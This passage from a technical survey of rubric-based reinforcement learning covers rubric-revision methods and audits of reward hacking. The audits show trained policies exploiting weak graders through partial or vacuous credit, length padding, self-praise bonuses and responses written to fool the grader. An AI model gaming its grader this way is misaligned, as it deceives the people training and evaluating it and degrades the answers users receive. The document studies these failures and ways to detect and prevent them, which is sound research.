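| Expert win rate | 31.9 | 51.8 | 61.0 | 56.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 34.7 | 36.2 | 37.6 | 38.1 |
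| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.2 | 79.9 | 80.0 | 80.5 |

The headline gain of "up to 8%" over human-written rubrics comes from AlpacaEval, where the table lists 8.6 percentage points. The largest gain with length controlled is 3.5 points, so longer responses may account for much of the difference. The gains on other benchmarks are 4.1 points on Arena-Hard, 1.9 on GPQA-Diamond and 0.6 on GSM8K.

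Writing criteria by comparing two responses also worked better than writing them from one. When o3-mini wrote new criteria from single responses by the starting model, the policy did nearly as well on the held-out rubrics, scoring 62.9 on the general set and 40.9 on the expert set, but its GPQA-Diamond score fell to 33.6, below the starting model's.

Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for adding criteria. Let $g_U$ be the policy update that the true reward would produce and $g_R$ the update from the current rubric. Then

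$$\lVert g_U-g_R\rVert_2 \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\rVert^2}\;\lVert w_I\rVert_1$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $\lVert w_I\rVert_1$ is the total absolute weight of the criteria missing from the rubric. Adding a missing criterion lowers the bound. However, the result assumes that every criterion in the rubric belongs to the true reward and has the right weight. It offers no protection against a new criterion that is wrong or irrelevant.

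### Evolving rubrics for research reports

Writing a complete rubric for a research report in advance is especially hard because what the report should contain depends partly on what the search finds. In 2025, Shao, Asai and colleagues trained DR Tulu, a model that searches for sources and writes cited reports, with rubrics that change during training. The initial criteria stay in place. GPT-4.1 reads the current responses and existing criteria, then adds new criteria to a separate pool. The system removes criteria from this pool when they no longer distinguish between responses.

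Two later teams tried this approach on other tasks. In *EvoRubric*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions. Its HealthBench score was 38.9 with fixed rubrics written by the untrained model, 39.5 when that model also added criteria during training, and 42.3 when GPT-4.1 added them. Most of the gain therefore depended on a stronger rubric writer.

In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4B model to write video scripts. The model scored lower with their adaptation of DR Tulu's method (70.4) than with fixed rubrics (72.0). The adaptation kept up to five added criteria per prompt, choosing those whose scores varied most. Varied scores don't necessarily reflect important differences in quality, which could explain the result. Neither experiment tests DR Tulu as a whole, since the full system also learns to search and cite sources.

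### Replacing only saturated criteria

Tian and colleagues' own method, RARE, changes less of the rubric. It replaces a criterion only when all eight responses get full marks on it. GPT-5.4 looks for remaining differences between the responses and writes up to three replacements, each worth as many points as the criterion it replaces. The judge then scores the responses on the new criteria, and all other scores stay the same. RARE keeps criteria that every response fails because they may describe something the policy still needs to learn.

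In one example, all eight scripts for a ghost story included the elements the user had requested. The replacement criterion required the ending to explain the earlier clues. One script kept full marks, but another got zero because its ghost turned out to be a fear of failure, which left the supernatural events unexplained.

The team compared replacement criteria that reward a desired quality with ones that reward the absence of an observed flaw. Scores are out of 100 and are averaged across three types of video and four training runs.

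| Training rubric | Score |
|---|---|
| Starting model, no training | 63.7 |
| Fixed rubric for each prompt | 72.0 |
| Fixed rubric for each video type | 72.8 |
| Replacements that reward qualities | 74.0 |
| Both kinds of replacement | 74.6 |
| Replacements that target flaws | 75.8 |

The reported gain of 3.8 points is over the fixed rubric for each prompt, and the gain over the better fixed rubric is 3.0 points. GPT-5.4 wrote the replacements and graded the final scripts, so its preferences could have affected both. A small human study gives more independent support. Five computer science PhD students compared 60 pairs of scripts, with three ratings per pair, without knowing which model had written each script. The majority preferred the flaw-focused policy in 38 pairs and the fixed-rubric policy in 13.

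RARE's rubric writer can read the policy's latest responses, whereas the model that wrote Gunjal and colleagues' pitfall criteria had to predict the policy's mistakes. This may be why RARE's flaw-focused criteria helped and the pitfall criteria did not.

### Training the rubric writer with the policy

Guan and colleagues' EvoRubric trains a single model to do both jobs. For each prompt, it writes eight responses and then four candidate sets of new criteria based on them. A frozen copy of the starting model removes invalid criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B grades the responses on the rest. The policy learns to write rubrics from the reward

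$$R_{\text{gen}} = \tilde\rho + r_{\text{meta}} + r_{\text{disc}} - p$$

where $r_{\text{meta}}$ is the share of criteria judged valid and $r_{\text{disc}}$ rewards criteria that separate the responses. The term $\tilde\rho$ measures how well a set's scores agree with those from the other sets, and $p$ penalises long rubrics and excess criteria. Selected criteria go into a memory of up to ten per prompt, alongside a fixed base rubric.

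EvoRubric's 8B policy averaged 56.3 across five medical, writing and science benchmarks, compared with 52.9 for fixed rubrics and 53.2 for a separate, untrained rubric writer of the same size. At 14B, EvoRubric averaged 61.1 and both alternatives about 59.1. On HealthBench, EvoRubric scored 45.1, compared with 42.3 for the version in which GPT-4.1 added the criteria.

The four sets can agree and still be wrong, because the same model writes them all and can repeat the same mistake. Removing the validity check raised the share of criteria in the final memory that annotators judged invalid from 5% to 39%. The HealthBench score fell by only 2.0 points, but the score on LLMEval-Med, a Chinese medical benchmark, fell from 53.8 to 47.8, below the untrained model's 49.3.

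Human raters also compared responses to 50 medical prompts without knowing which model had written them. They preferred EvoRubric's responses overall more often than those from either version with a separate rubric writer. Its largest advantages were in conciseness and relevance, while the other versions did better on completeness. Factual accuracy was about equal.

### Introducing criteria in sequence

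In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), training on a single fiction-writing criterion for 200 steps kept improving performance on that criterion, but overall story quality peaked at about step 100 and then declined. The paper's method therefore starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half of the weight, and the earlier ones share the rest.

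The method also scores responses by comparing them. A frozen copy of the starting model compares every pair of responses in the group on each criterion. If $y_{i\succ j}^{(m)}$ is 1 when the judge prefers response $i$ to response $j$ on criterion $m$, and 0 otherwise, the score of response $i$ in a group of $G$ is

$$R_i^{(m)}=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}y_{i\succ j}^{(m)}$$

The team trained Qwen3-4B with and without each component. FictionBench results are win rates against the starting model, judged by GPT-5.2. The HealthBench columns show the reported improvement over that model.

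| Training method | FictionBench | HealthBench | HealthBench, consensus criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, separate scores | 57.5% | +8.26% | +7.53% |
| Fixed rubric, pairwise scores | 69.6% | – | – |
| Criteria in sequence, separate scores | 55.7% | +13.40% | +23.87% |
| Criteria in sequence, pairwise scores | 73.9% | +14.60% | +25.38% |
| Instance-specific rubrics | – | +13.52% | +10.52% |

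Pairwise scoring produced most of the gain in fiction, while introducing criteria in sequence produced most of it in medicine. Motwani and colleagues attribute this to the different kinds of criteria in the two fields. A judge can check fairly well whether a single response lists a treatment's side effects, but judging a plot is easier when there is another to compare it with.

The order of the criteria mattered less than the name "curriculum" suggests, since three random orders gave FictionBench win rates between 73.9% and 81.0%. Randomly dropping criteria from the fixed rubric, which is similar to Rubric Dropout, also raised the win rate from 57.5% to 65.7%. Three professional annotators preferred the full method's stories to the untrained model's 70.5% of the time, but they did not compare them with stories from a policy trained on a fixed rubric.

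### Weighted sums and easy criteria

Even when every criterion separates the responses, a weighted sum can favour the wrong one. Suppose a rubric has four equally weighted criteria, three about style and one about the user's main requirement, each scored out of 10. A polished response scores 10 on each style criterion but 2 on the requirement, for an average of 8.0. A plainer response scores 8 on each style criterion and 7 on the requirement, for an average of 7.75. The polished response scores higher overall because its two-point leads on the three easy style criteria add up to more than its five-point deficit on the hard requirement.

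Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Focal Reward*, correct this by changing the weights for each group of responses:

$$w'_k \propto w_k\,(1-P_k+\epsilon)^\gamma$$

Here $P_k$ is the group's average score on criterion $k$, scaled from 0 to 1, with higher-reward responses counting for more. $\epsilon$ is a small constant, and $\gamma$, which the team set to 2, controls how strongly weight moves toward unmet criteria. If $P_k$ is 0.9 for each style criterion and 0.45 for the requirement, the requirement's share of the weight rises from 25% to about 91%. The plainer response then scores higher, 7.1 to 2.7.

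The rewards in these experiments, including those for the baselines with fixed weights, depend on which responses in a group beat which others. The results below are averages over six benchmarks for the better version of each method.

| Policy | Fixed weights | Focal Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 43.5 | 45.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.6 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 66.4 | 68.9 |

Focal Reward beat the best fixed-weight baseline in all 18 comparisons (three policies on six benchmarks) when it started from weights predicted by GPT-4o, and in 17 when it started from equal weights. Stricter rules, including one that let failures on hard requirements override other scores and one that focused on the lowest criterion score, did worse than equal weights on average for all three policies. Making one requirement decisive, which might have seemed sensible in the bicarbonate example, can therefore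 discard too much information.

Reweighting can also increase the influence of a bad criterion. If only a few responses met the criterion about the misspelled "immulcifiers", and they did so by inventing an explanation, Focal Reward would increase that criterion's weight and so reward the invention more.

Pairwise scores never all reach the maximum, however good the responses are, because the average win rate in a group is always 50%. But pairwise scoring has a similar weakness. The judge has to pick a winner even when it can't detect a real difference, and its choice may then depend on which response comes first, as it often did in Jia and colleagues' experiment.

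### New aspects of quality or only new differences

RuACT provides the clearest evidence that separating responses isn't enough. Splitting saturated criteria into narrower ones raised the share of response pairs with different rewards from 65.9% to 88.9%. Agreement with an independent judge's quality rankings rose much less, from 57.7% to 60.8%, where chance is 50%. Shuffling the narrower criteria separated even more pairs (90.4%), but agreement fell to 53.6%, below the original rubric's 57.7%.

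Some revised rubrics contain new aspects of quality. Annotators with experience of medical rubrics examined the criteria in EvoRubric's memory for 20 prompts. After four rounds of training, they judged 118 of 157 criteria (75%) to be valid, distinct and not already in the base rubric, down from 89% after the first round. New criteria also raised the HealthBench score from 41.8 to 44.6 when the base rubric came from experts.

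The additions can also be repetitive or conflicting. For a chemistry prompt with 20 human-written criteria, OnlineRubrics added 13 more. At least four largely repeated the originals, including one about naming chemicals correctly. One required a concise response, conflicting with others that required purification steps, reaction monitoring and advice on scaling up production. Another penalised switching languages partway through. People writing criteria might not think to mention this fault, but o3-mini had been instructed to look for it.

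Rubric Curriculum RL and Focal Reward both improved on fixed rubrics without adding any criteria, so some of the gain from a revised rubric may come simply from changing what the policy is optimising. A better policy therefore doesn't prove that the new criteria capture something important.

Comparing a policy's own responses also can't reveal an error they all share. If every response recommended the same wrong drug, o3-mini would find no difference to turn into a criterion. Zhang, Wang and colleagues refined their rubrics using responses from other models, which can expose such errors if those models don't make the same mistake.

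## Audits of what rubric-trained models learn to exploit

A rubric score can rise because the policy's answers are better, because the policy has learned what the grader wrongly accepts, or because it has improved only at what the rubric lists. The scores in the training log don't show which cause is responsible, since they all come from the same grader and rubric. An audit rescores the responses with evaluators not used in training.

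Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI published an audit in May 2026 that examines grader errors and rubric gaps separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in four GRPO runs, two on medical prompts and two on science prompts, using prompts and model-written rubrics from the public dataset RubricHub. In each field, GPT-4o-mini graded one run and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B graded the other, with all other settings the same. Three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then regraded the responses on the same criteria at regular checkpoints.

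### Grader errors before training

The team chose the two graders by comparing seven candidates with the majority vote of the three reference models on responses from the untrained policy. The table shows each kind of error as a share of all criteria.

| Grader | Medicine, wrongly passed | Medicine, wrongly failed | Science, wrongly passed | Science, wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
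| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0% | 4.5% | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 7.7% | 1.4% | 8.4% | 1.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 7.7% | 2.9% | 13.0% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

All seven models wrongly passed more criteria than they wrongly failed. Qwen3-30B-A3B did far worse than the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, so size is a poor guide to reliability. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, a close relative of Qwen3-30B-A3B, supplied the rewards for ORBIT's medical training.

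The reference models are fallible too. Against about 3,200 expert verdicts in each field, they reached a macro-F1 of 79.4 to 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5. The expert verdicts therefore confirm that GPT-4o-mini is the weaker grader, but they don't show that the reference models are better than GPT-OSS-120B, so when the reference models and GPT-OSS-120B disagree, either could be right. Grading each medical criterion in a separate request changed agreement with the experts by less than 1.5 points.

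### How exploitation grows

Mahmoud and colleagues look at the criteria that the training grader newly credits in each window of training steps. The exploitation rate is the share of those credits that all three reference models reject:

$$E_t = P(\text{all three reject the criterion} \mid \text{the training grader newly credits it in window } t)$$

With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

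The rise from the initial 39% suggests that the policy was learning from the grader's mistakes. The 39% alone isn't evidence of exploitation. Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly passed 10.3% of medical criteria and the policy met only about 29% of them, so roughly a third of the grader's passes would have been wrong anyway.

The 65% rate also covers only new credits, so it doesn't mean that two-thirds of the policy's reward was false. The medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini did improve on the rubric, with its score from the reference models rising from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipping to 0.36 by step 450.

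When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with 14B and 32B policies, the exploitation rate again climbed by about 25 points, although the reference models gave the larger policies higher scores.

### What the weak grader accepts

GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence diagnosis of each exploited criterion, and a smaller model sorted the diagnoses into types. In one type, the grader gives credit to a response that meets only part of a compound criterion. For example, if a criterion asks for at least three items with an explanation of each, the grader may accept several items without explanations.

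Graders also give credit for things a response only implies. A grader might pass a response that makes the right recommendation but omits the reason the criterion requires. Graders also accept responses that mention the right topic without making the required claim. In the bicarbonate example, a grader would give credit for a general remark about cautious dosing when the criterion requires about 150 mEq over four hours.

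*MetaRubric* (2026) describes a similar error, "Vacuous Credit," in which generic statements earn credit meant for specific information or actions. A response that omits a required action can then score as high as one that includes it, so the reward does not push the policy toward the harder response.

### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Having three frontier models regrade every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no grader, which they call the self-internalization gap. The policy writes a response with the rubric in its instructions. The same policy then calculates how probable that response is with and without the rubric:

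$$\Delta_t = \ell_t^{\text{prompt}} - \ell_t^{\text{cond}}$$

Here $\ell_t^{\text{prompt}}$ is the log-probability the policy assigns to the response given only the prompt, and $\ell_t^{\text{cond}}$ is the log-probability given the rubric as well. The gap starts below zero because the policy is less likely to write such a response without the rubric. As the policy learns to satisfy the rubric without being shown it, the gap moves toward zero. In the runs with the weak grader, the gap later stalled and moved away from zero again.

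For the 7B and 14B policies, the gap was closest to zero at the step where the reference models' score peaked (steps 250 and 200, respectively). For the 32B policy, this happened 75 steps before the peak. Stopping when the gap was closest to zero lost at most 0.13 points of the reference score, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points when the team picked the checkpoint with the highest training reward. The method is therefore accurate, but its benefit in these runs was small.

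It also can't detect anything missing from the rubric, because its target is a response that follows the rubric. Such responses do meet the listed criteria well. With the medical rubric in its instructions, even the untrained policy scored 0.75, about twice the highest score the weakly graded policy reached without the rubric.

### Better rubric scores and worse answers

A better grader reduced exploitation, but judges still preferred the trained policy only when they had the rubric. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three frontier models compare the trained and untrained policies on 500 prompts. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when they didn't.

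The rubric-free judges also rated five qualities and overall quality from 1 to 7. The team repeated the test on HealthBench conversations, which the policy hadn't seen in training, and the table includes those results.

| Quality | RubricHub, untrained | RubricHub, trained | HealthBench, untrained | HealthBench, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
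| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger grader, reduced the drop in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But even in the science run with the stronger grader, the trained policy won only 37.6% of the rubric-free comparisons.

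The policy's HealthBench score did not reflect this. With GPT-4.1 as the grader, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.319 by step 350 and was still 0.316 at step 450. The weakly graded policy peaked at 0.293 and fell back to 0.277. A team using HealthBench as its only outside check would have concluded that the strongly graded run had succeeded.

On the 718 HealthBench prompts where judging with the rubric and judging without it both produced a winner, the trained policy won 68% of comparisons with the rubric and 43% without it. The main medical results from Gunjal and colleagues and from ORBIT are HealthBench scores, which are themselves based on rubrics, so they can't rule out the same loss of quality.

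### Is the rubric to blame?

Mahmoud and colleagues trace the problem to what the rubrics reward. They used a language model to sort 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight. Specific factual statements accounted for 49.4% and lists of items for 17.9%. Absence-based criteria, including checks that the response contains no errors, carried 8.6%. During training, the share of presence-based criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

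This fits the argument that a rubric author can list what to include but not every way to go wrong. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Across checkpoints for the same prompt, presence-based scores rose with response length (a correlation of 0.53) and, more weakly, with the number of false claims (0.20). But these are correlations, and no run changed the balance of the criteria while holding everything else fixed. Each configuration was also trained only once.

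The rubric-free judges had no rubric for the individual prompt, but several of their general instructions count against long answers. Conciseness and relevance both penalise padding. The scale for factual correctness depends on the number of false claims, not their share: one or two earn a 5, and three or four earn a 3. If an untrained policy makes ten claims, one of them false, and a trained policy makes 30, three of them false, their error rates are the same but the trained policy is rated two points lower. Something like this may have happened, because presence-based scores had practically no correlation with the share of claims that were false (−0.01).

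The lower ratings may still be right, because a patient who reads three false claims is worse off than one who reads one, even if the longer answer also contains more true claims. Model judges usually favour long answers, but all three preferred the short ones here. The exact size of that preference depends on instructions that Mahmoud and colleagues wrote, though, and no doctor compared the two policies' responses.

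In Goel and colleagues' study, by contrast, human experts preferred the rubric-trained model's research plans overall. The study limited plans to 750 words, which is tighter than the 2,000 tokens Mahmoud and colleagues allowed. A tighter limit might therefore prevent part of the decline, although the tasks and policies also differed.

It is also unclear whether rubrics written by experts would have the same effect. Models often write poor rubrics, and *RubricBench* (2026) reports that model-written ones missed nearly half of the critical constraints. In HealthBench's mostly physician-written rubrics, absence-based criteria carry 22.5% of the weight. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this better balance explains the smaller effects on HealthBench. But it can't explain the smaller drop in rubric-free ratings, because the judges never saw HealthBench's rubrics and the policy never trained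 on them. A simpler explanation is that responses became only 1.7 times as long on HealthBench prompts, compared with 2.8 times on RubricHub's. Testing expert rubrics would require training a policy on them and then judging its responses without them.

### Dropping criteria at random

Rubric Dropout, from Yang and colleagues, tries to prevent a policy from relying on the same shortcut at every step. Each time a prompt comes up, the method removes a random share of its criteria, always keeping at least three, and computes the reward from the rest:

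$$\tilde R(y;m)=\frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k(y)}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

where $s_k$ is the verdict on criterion $k$ and $m_k$ is 1 if the criterion stays and 0 if it doesn't. All responses to the prompt face the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them.

On average, dropout leaves the relative advantages unchanged before GRPO standardises them, but it adds more noise when a response's lead depends on a single criterion. Suppose two responses each lead their group's average by 0.4, one because of a single criterion and the other by 0.1 on each of four. With a dropout rate of 50%, both have an expected lead of 0.2, but the standard deviation is 0.2 for the first and 0.1 for the second. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not a proof, for why dropout should slow the learning of narrow tricks.

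They trained Qwen3 models on RubricHub with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policy on HealthBench-Hard or on ResearchQA, a set of research questions with rubrics. The table gives Claude's scores for the 8B policy. The last column is the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini passed and Claude rejected.

| Test and dropout rate | Best score | Average score, steps 400–600 | Wrongly passed |
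|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard, none | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4% |
| HealthBench-Hard, about 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.9% |
| HealthBench-Hard, about 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2% |
| ResearchQA, none | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3% |
| ResearchQA, about 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.8% |
| ResearchQA, about 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5% |

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. On ResearchQA, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. On both tests, stopping a run without dropout at its best checkpoint would have produced a better policy than training to the end with dropout. Dropout is therefore most useful to teams that can't afford regular checks by a stronger grader, which here cost about 20 times as much.

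The drop rate also matters, since dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none on the medical task. Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method too, because if two criteria reward the same thing, dropping half of the criteria independently removes both only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tested a version that drops similar criteria together, and it scored higher at every model size on both tests.

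Giving more weight to informative criteria had the opposite effect. POW3R, which favours the criteria on which sampled responses differ most, averaged 27.0 on HealthBench-Hard late in training, compared with 28.2 without any intervention. Yang and colleagues suspect that POW3R puts more pressure on the criteria that the policy is already learning to game.

In these experiments, dropout reduced the exploitation of a weak grader. Claude and GPT-4o-mini both graded with rubrics, so the results don't show whether judges without rubrics would prefer the resulting policy. Random dropout is also as likely to remove the few absence-based criteria as any others.

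### Checking criteria with programs

A grader has less room for error if it doesn't decide whether an answer is right. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to questions about images. In its method, RLR³, a language model extracts a value from the response, such as a time or a position in the image, and a program compares it with the correct value. A judge handles the criteria that a program can't check, about 39% of those in the team's test set.

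The extractor isn't given the correct value, so it can't copy that value when the response fails to give one. Neither the extractor nor the judge is given the image, because either might solve the problem itself and credit the response with the solution.

The team audited this system with 1,000 deliberately flawed responses, divided equally among four types. The table shows how often each version gave undeserved credit.

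| Flaw in the response | RLR³ | Without programs | With correct values visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| No final answer | 11.5% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Irrelevant | 1.5% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Wrong but plausible | 5.6% | 7.1% | 7.5% |
| Written to fool the grader | 18.0% | 21.2% | 22.4% |

Accuracy on ordinary responses stayed near 95% in every version, so testing only on those responses would have missed these differences. The improvements are modest and, with 250 responses of each type, measured somewhat imprecisely. On responses written to fool the grader, criteria checked by a program received undeserved credit 21.4% of the time, compared with 13.7% for criteria left to the judge. A program can compare two values correctly and still be wrong if the extractor gives it a value that the response never stated.

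RLR³ also withholds the whole reward when a response clearly fails an essential criterion, so minor points can't make up for it. On 15 benchmarks, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B averaged 77.7 to 78.2 after RLR³ training, depending on the training data, and 76.4 to 77.4 after RLVR. This comparison shows that adding criteria to a known answer helps, but not that program checks reduce hacking during training, since the audit used prepared responses and the RLVR baseline had no rubric. Program checks would also cover less of a medical or legal rubric, where few criteria reduce to a value that a program can compare.

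### Planting a known bias to test detection

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows exactly which biases the grader has or when the policy began to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, created a test environment called CHERRL in which both are easier to establish. (This isn't the team behind ORBIT.) They add a bonus for an irrelevant feature to the score from an ordinary judge:

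$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + \alpha\, b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ was 0.5 in the main experiments. The four features were particular words, a particular format, a tone of blessing, and praise for the response itself. The policy trains on the biased score, while the team records the other one separately.

Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs across instruction following and medicine. In medicine, training without the bonus raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. The score fell to 36.1 with a bonus for self-praise, and rose to 44.4 with the bonus for words and 43.2 with the bonus for tone. Arena-Hard scores showed little of this damage. One self-praising policy scored higher there than the policy trained without a bonus (10.5 against 8.5), perhaps because that benchmark's judge also favors self-praise.

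Exploitation began between step 68 and step 478. It tended to begin earlier when the feature appeared about as often in good responses as in bad ones during the first 60 steps. Self-praise was more common in bad responses, and the policy took more than 450 steps to start exploiting it in both fields. This pattern is based on only six runs, but it implies that a bias can go unexploited in a short pilot run and still be exploited in a longer one.

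Wang and colleagues then tested whether an AI agent could find when exploitation began from the training logs, without access to the unbiased score. Their best agent compared early and late responses, formed a hypothesis about the shortcut and narrowed down when it appeared. It detected exploitation in all six runs, and its estimates of the starting step differed from the reference by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors, which examined each step separately, missed three of the six. Since all six runs contained exploitation, this comparison doesn't measure false alarms. Each run also had only one planted bias, whereas a real grader has many.

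### Penalising what the rubric leaves out

Before training, *RubricArmor* looks for flaws that a rubric doesn't penalize. Dropout and program checks don't add these missing penalties. One language model writes a response that satisfies every criterion but has a serious flaw, and another confirms the flaw. A third revises the rubric, and the system keeps the revision only if the flawed response loses credit and a reviewer approves the new criteria. In one example, the original rubric requires only that the response name the capital of France, so a response that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks. The revised rubric also requires the correct location.

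Across nine sets of response pairs, the revised rubrics in *RubricArmor* picked the better response 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the refinement method from Zhang, Wang and colleagues and 70.1% for unrevised rubrics. When the system's responses weren't designed to fool the rubric, accuracy was only 72.8%. The paper also reports that its method had the best result in 13 of 15 training comparisons. But each repair addresses a flaw the attacking model found, and a policy may find others during training.

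*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) changes how the criteria combine. Its method, ProRubric, groups them into a few dimensions, and a response gets credit for a dimension only if it meets every criterion in it. Each dimension also has a failure clause that withholds the credit if, for example, the response delays urgent care. Extra content can't win that credit back, but a response can still make up for a failed dimension by doing well on the others.

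A more direct response to the imbalance is to raise the weight of absence-based criteria. In *Eat Your Precision* (2026), the grader reweights each of these criteria so that the penalty for violating it is at least as large as what the response could gain by adding content. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues examined, absence-based criteria would need more than ten times their current weight to match the presence-based ones.

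Heavier penalties help only if the grader can detect violations. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with a strong grader, the policy's score on criteria that check for factual errors rose from 36.2% to 39.1%, while the rubric-free judges' rating for factual correctness fell. If the grader misses false claims, giving those criteria more weight would reward the policy for making them.

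## Comparisons of expert-written and model-written rubrics

If model-written rubrics omit much of what matters, training on expert-written rubrics should produce a better policy. Gunjal and colleagues tested this on HealthBench by training the same policy with rubrics from different writers.

| Rubric writer | Saw a reference answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | Yes | 35.9% |
| Physicians | – | 34.8% |
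| GPT-4o | No | 34.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 32.7% |
| Qwen 72B | No | 32.7% |
| o3-mini | No | 32.4% |
| Qwen 7B | No | 31.9% |
| Qwen 32B | No | 31.1% |

The top two rows are effectively tied, since the gap between them is smaller than the gap between two apparently identical runs in the same paper. In this setting, a model given an expert's answer can write criteria about as well as experts can. It still needed someone with medical knowledge to supply that answer. When o3-mini wrote the criteria without it, the policy did little better than the 31.7% from a judge that read the reference answer and used no rubric.

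The physicians' rubrics should have had an advantage, because the test criteria came from the same project and followed the same conventions. They gained nothing from this, possibly because the comparison used implicit aggregation, which lets the grader partly compensate for a missing or badly weighted criterion. Summing separate verdicts doesn't allow this, so differences between rubric authors might matter more with that method.

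Gunjal and colleagues conclude that larger or more capable models generally write better rubrics. GPT-4o scored highest of the six models that wrote rubrics without references, but the other five show no clear trend. Qwen 7B scored higher than Qwen 32B, and o3-mini, a reasoning model, scored slightly lower than GPT-4o-mini. These five scores span only 1.6 points, and the paper gives no error bars for them.

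GPT-4o's rubrics also came within 0.6 points of the physicians' rubrics, although GPT-4o saw no expert answer. The evidence from training that reference answers help therefore comes only from o3-mini, the one model that wrote rubrics both with and without them. The choice of rubric writer mattered far more in the ORBIT experiments, possibly in part because ORBIT added up separate verdicts.

Reference answers also made rubrics more useful for judging. When models of several sizes scored a practitioner-approved answer and a deliberately altered alternative, they identified the approved answer most reliably with rubrics based on references, less reliably with rubrics written without them, and least reliably with no rubric. The reference was probably the approved answer itself, in which case the rubrics based on it described the answer that the judge was supposed to prefer.

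### A gap of 27 points on hard pairs

*RubricBench* reports much less favourable results for model-written rubrics. It contains 1,147 response pairs from existing preference datasets, covering chat, coding, science, instruction following and safety. Human annotators wrote 2 to 10 yes/no criteria for each instruction without seeing the responses. Two people worked independently, and a senior reviewer merged their lists.

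Seven language models then judged the pairs under three conditions: without a rubric, with criteria they had written themselves from the instruction, and with the human criteria.

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric | Gain from human rubric, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% | 27.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% | 28.3 |
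| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% | 28.3 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% | 27.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% | 24.9 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% | 22.1 |

The paper describes the gap as 27%, but the figure is in percentage points and matches the DeepSeek result. The average over all seven judges is about 26 points, or a relative improvement of 47%. The paper prints 27.3 for GPT-OSS-120B, which doesn't match the two accuracies it reports.

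Stronger judges did not write much better rubrics. The five judges that scored above 50% without a rubric gained only 1.6 to 4.4 points from writing their own. Extra computation didn't help either. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% with four sampled rubrics to 46.8% with 32, and two rounds of revision lowered it by a point. By contrast, Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% with just two human-written criteria drawn at random from each list.

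Part of the gap comes from how the benchmark was built. A pair qualified if the instruction was complex, or if the worse response looked better because it was much longer, better formatted or more confident. It also qualified if judge models made at least two distinct reasoning errors when evaluating it. This last rule selects pairs partly because models fail on them, so the gap on ordinary pairs is probably smaller.

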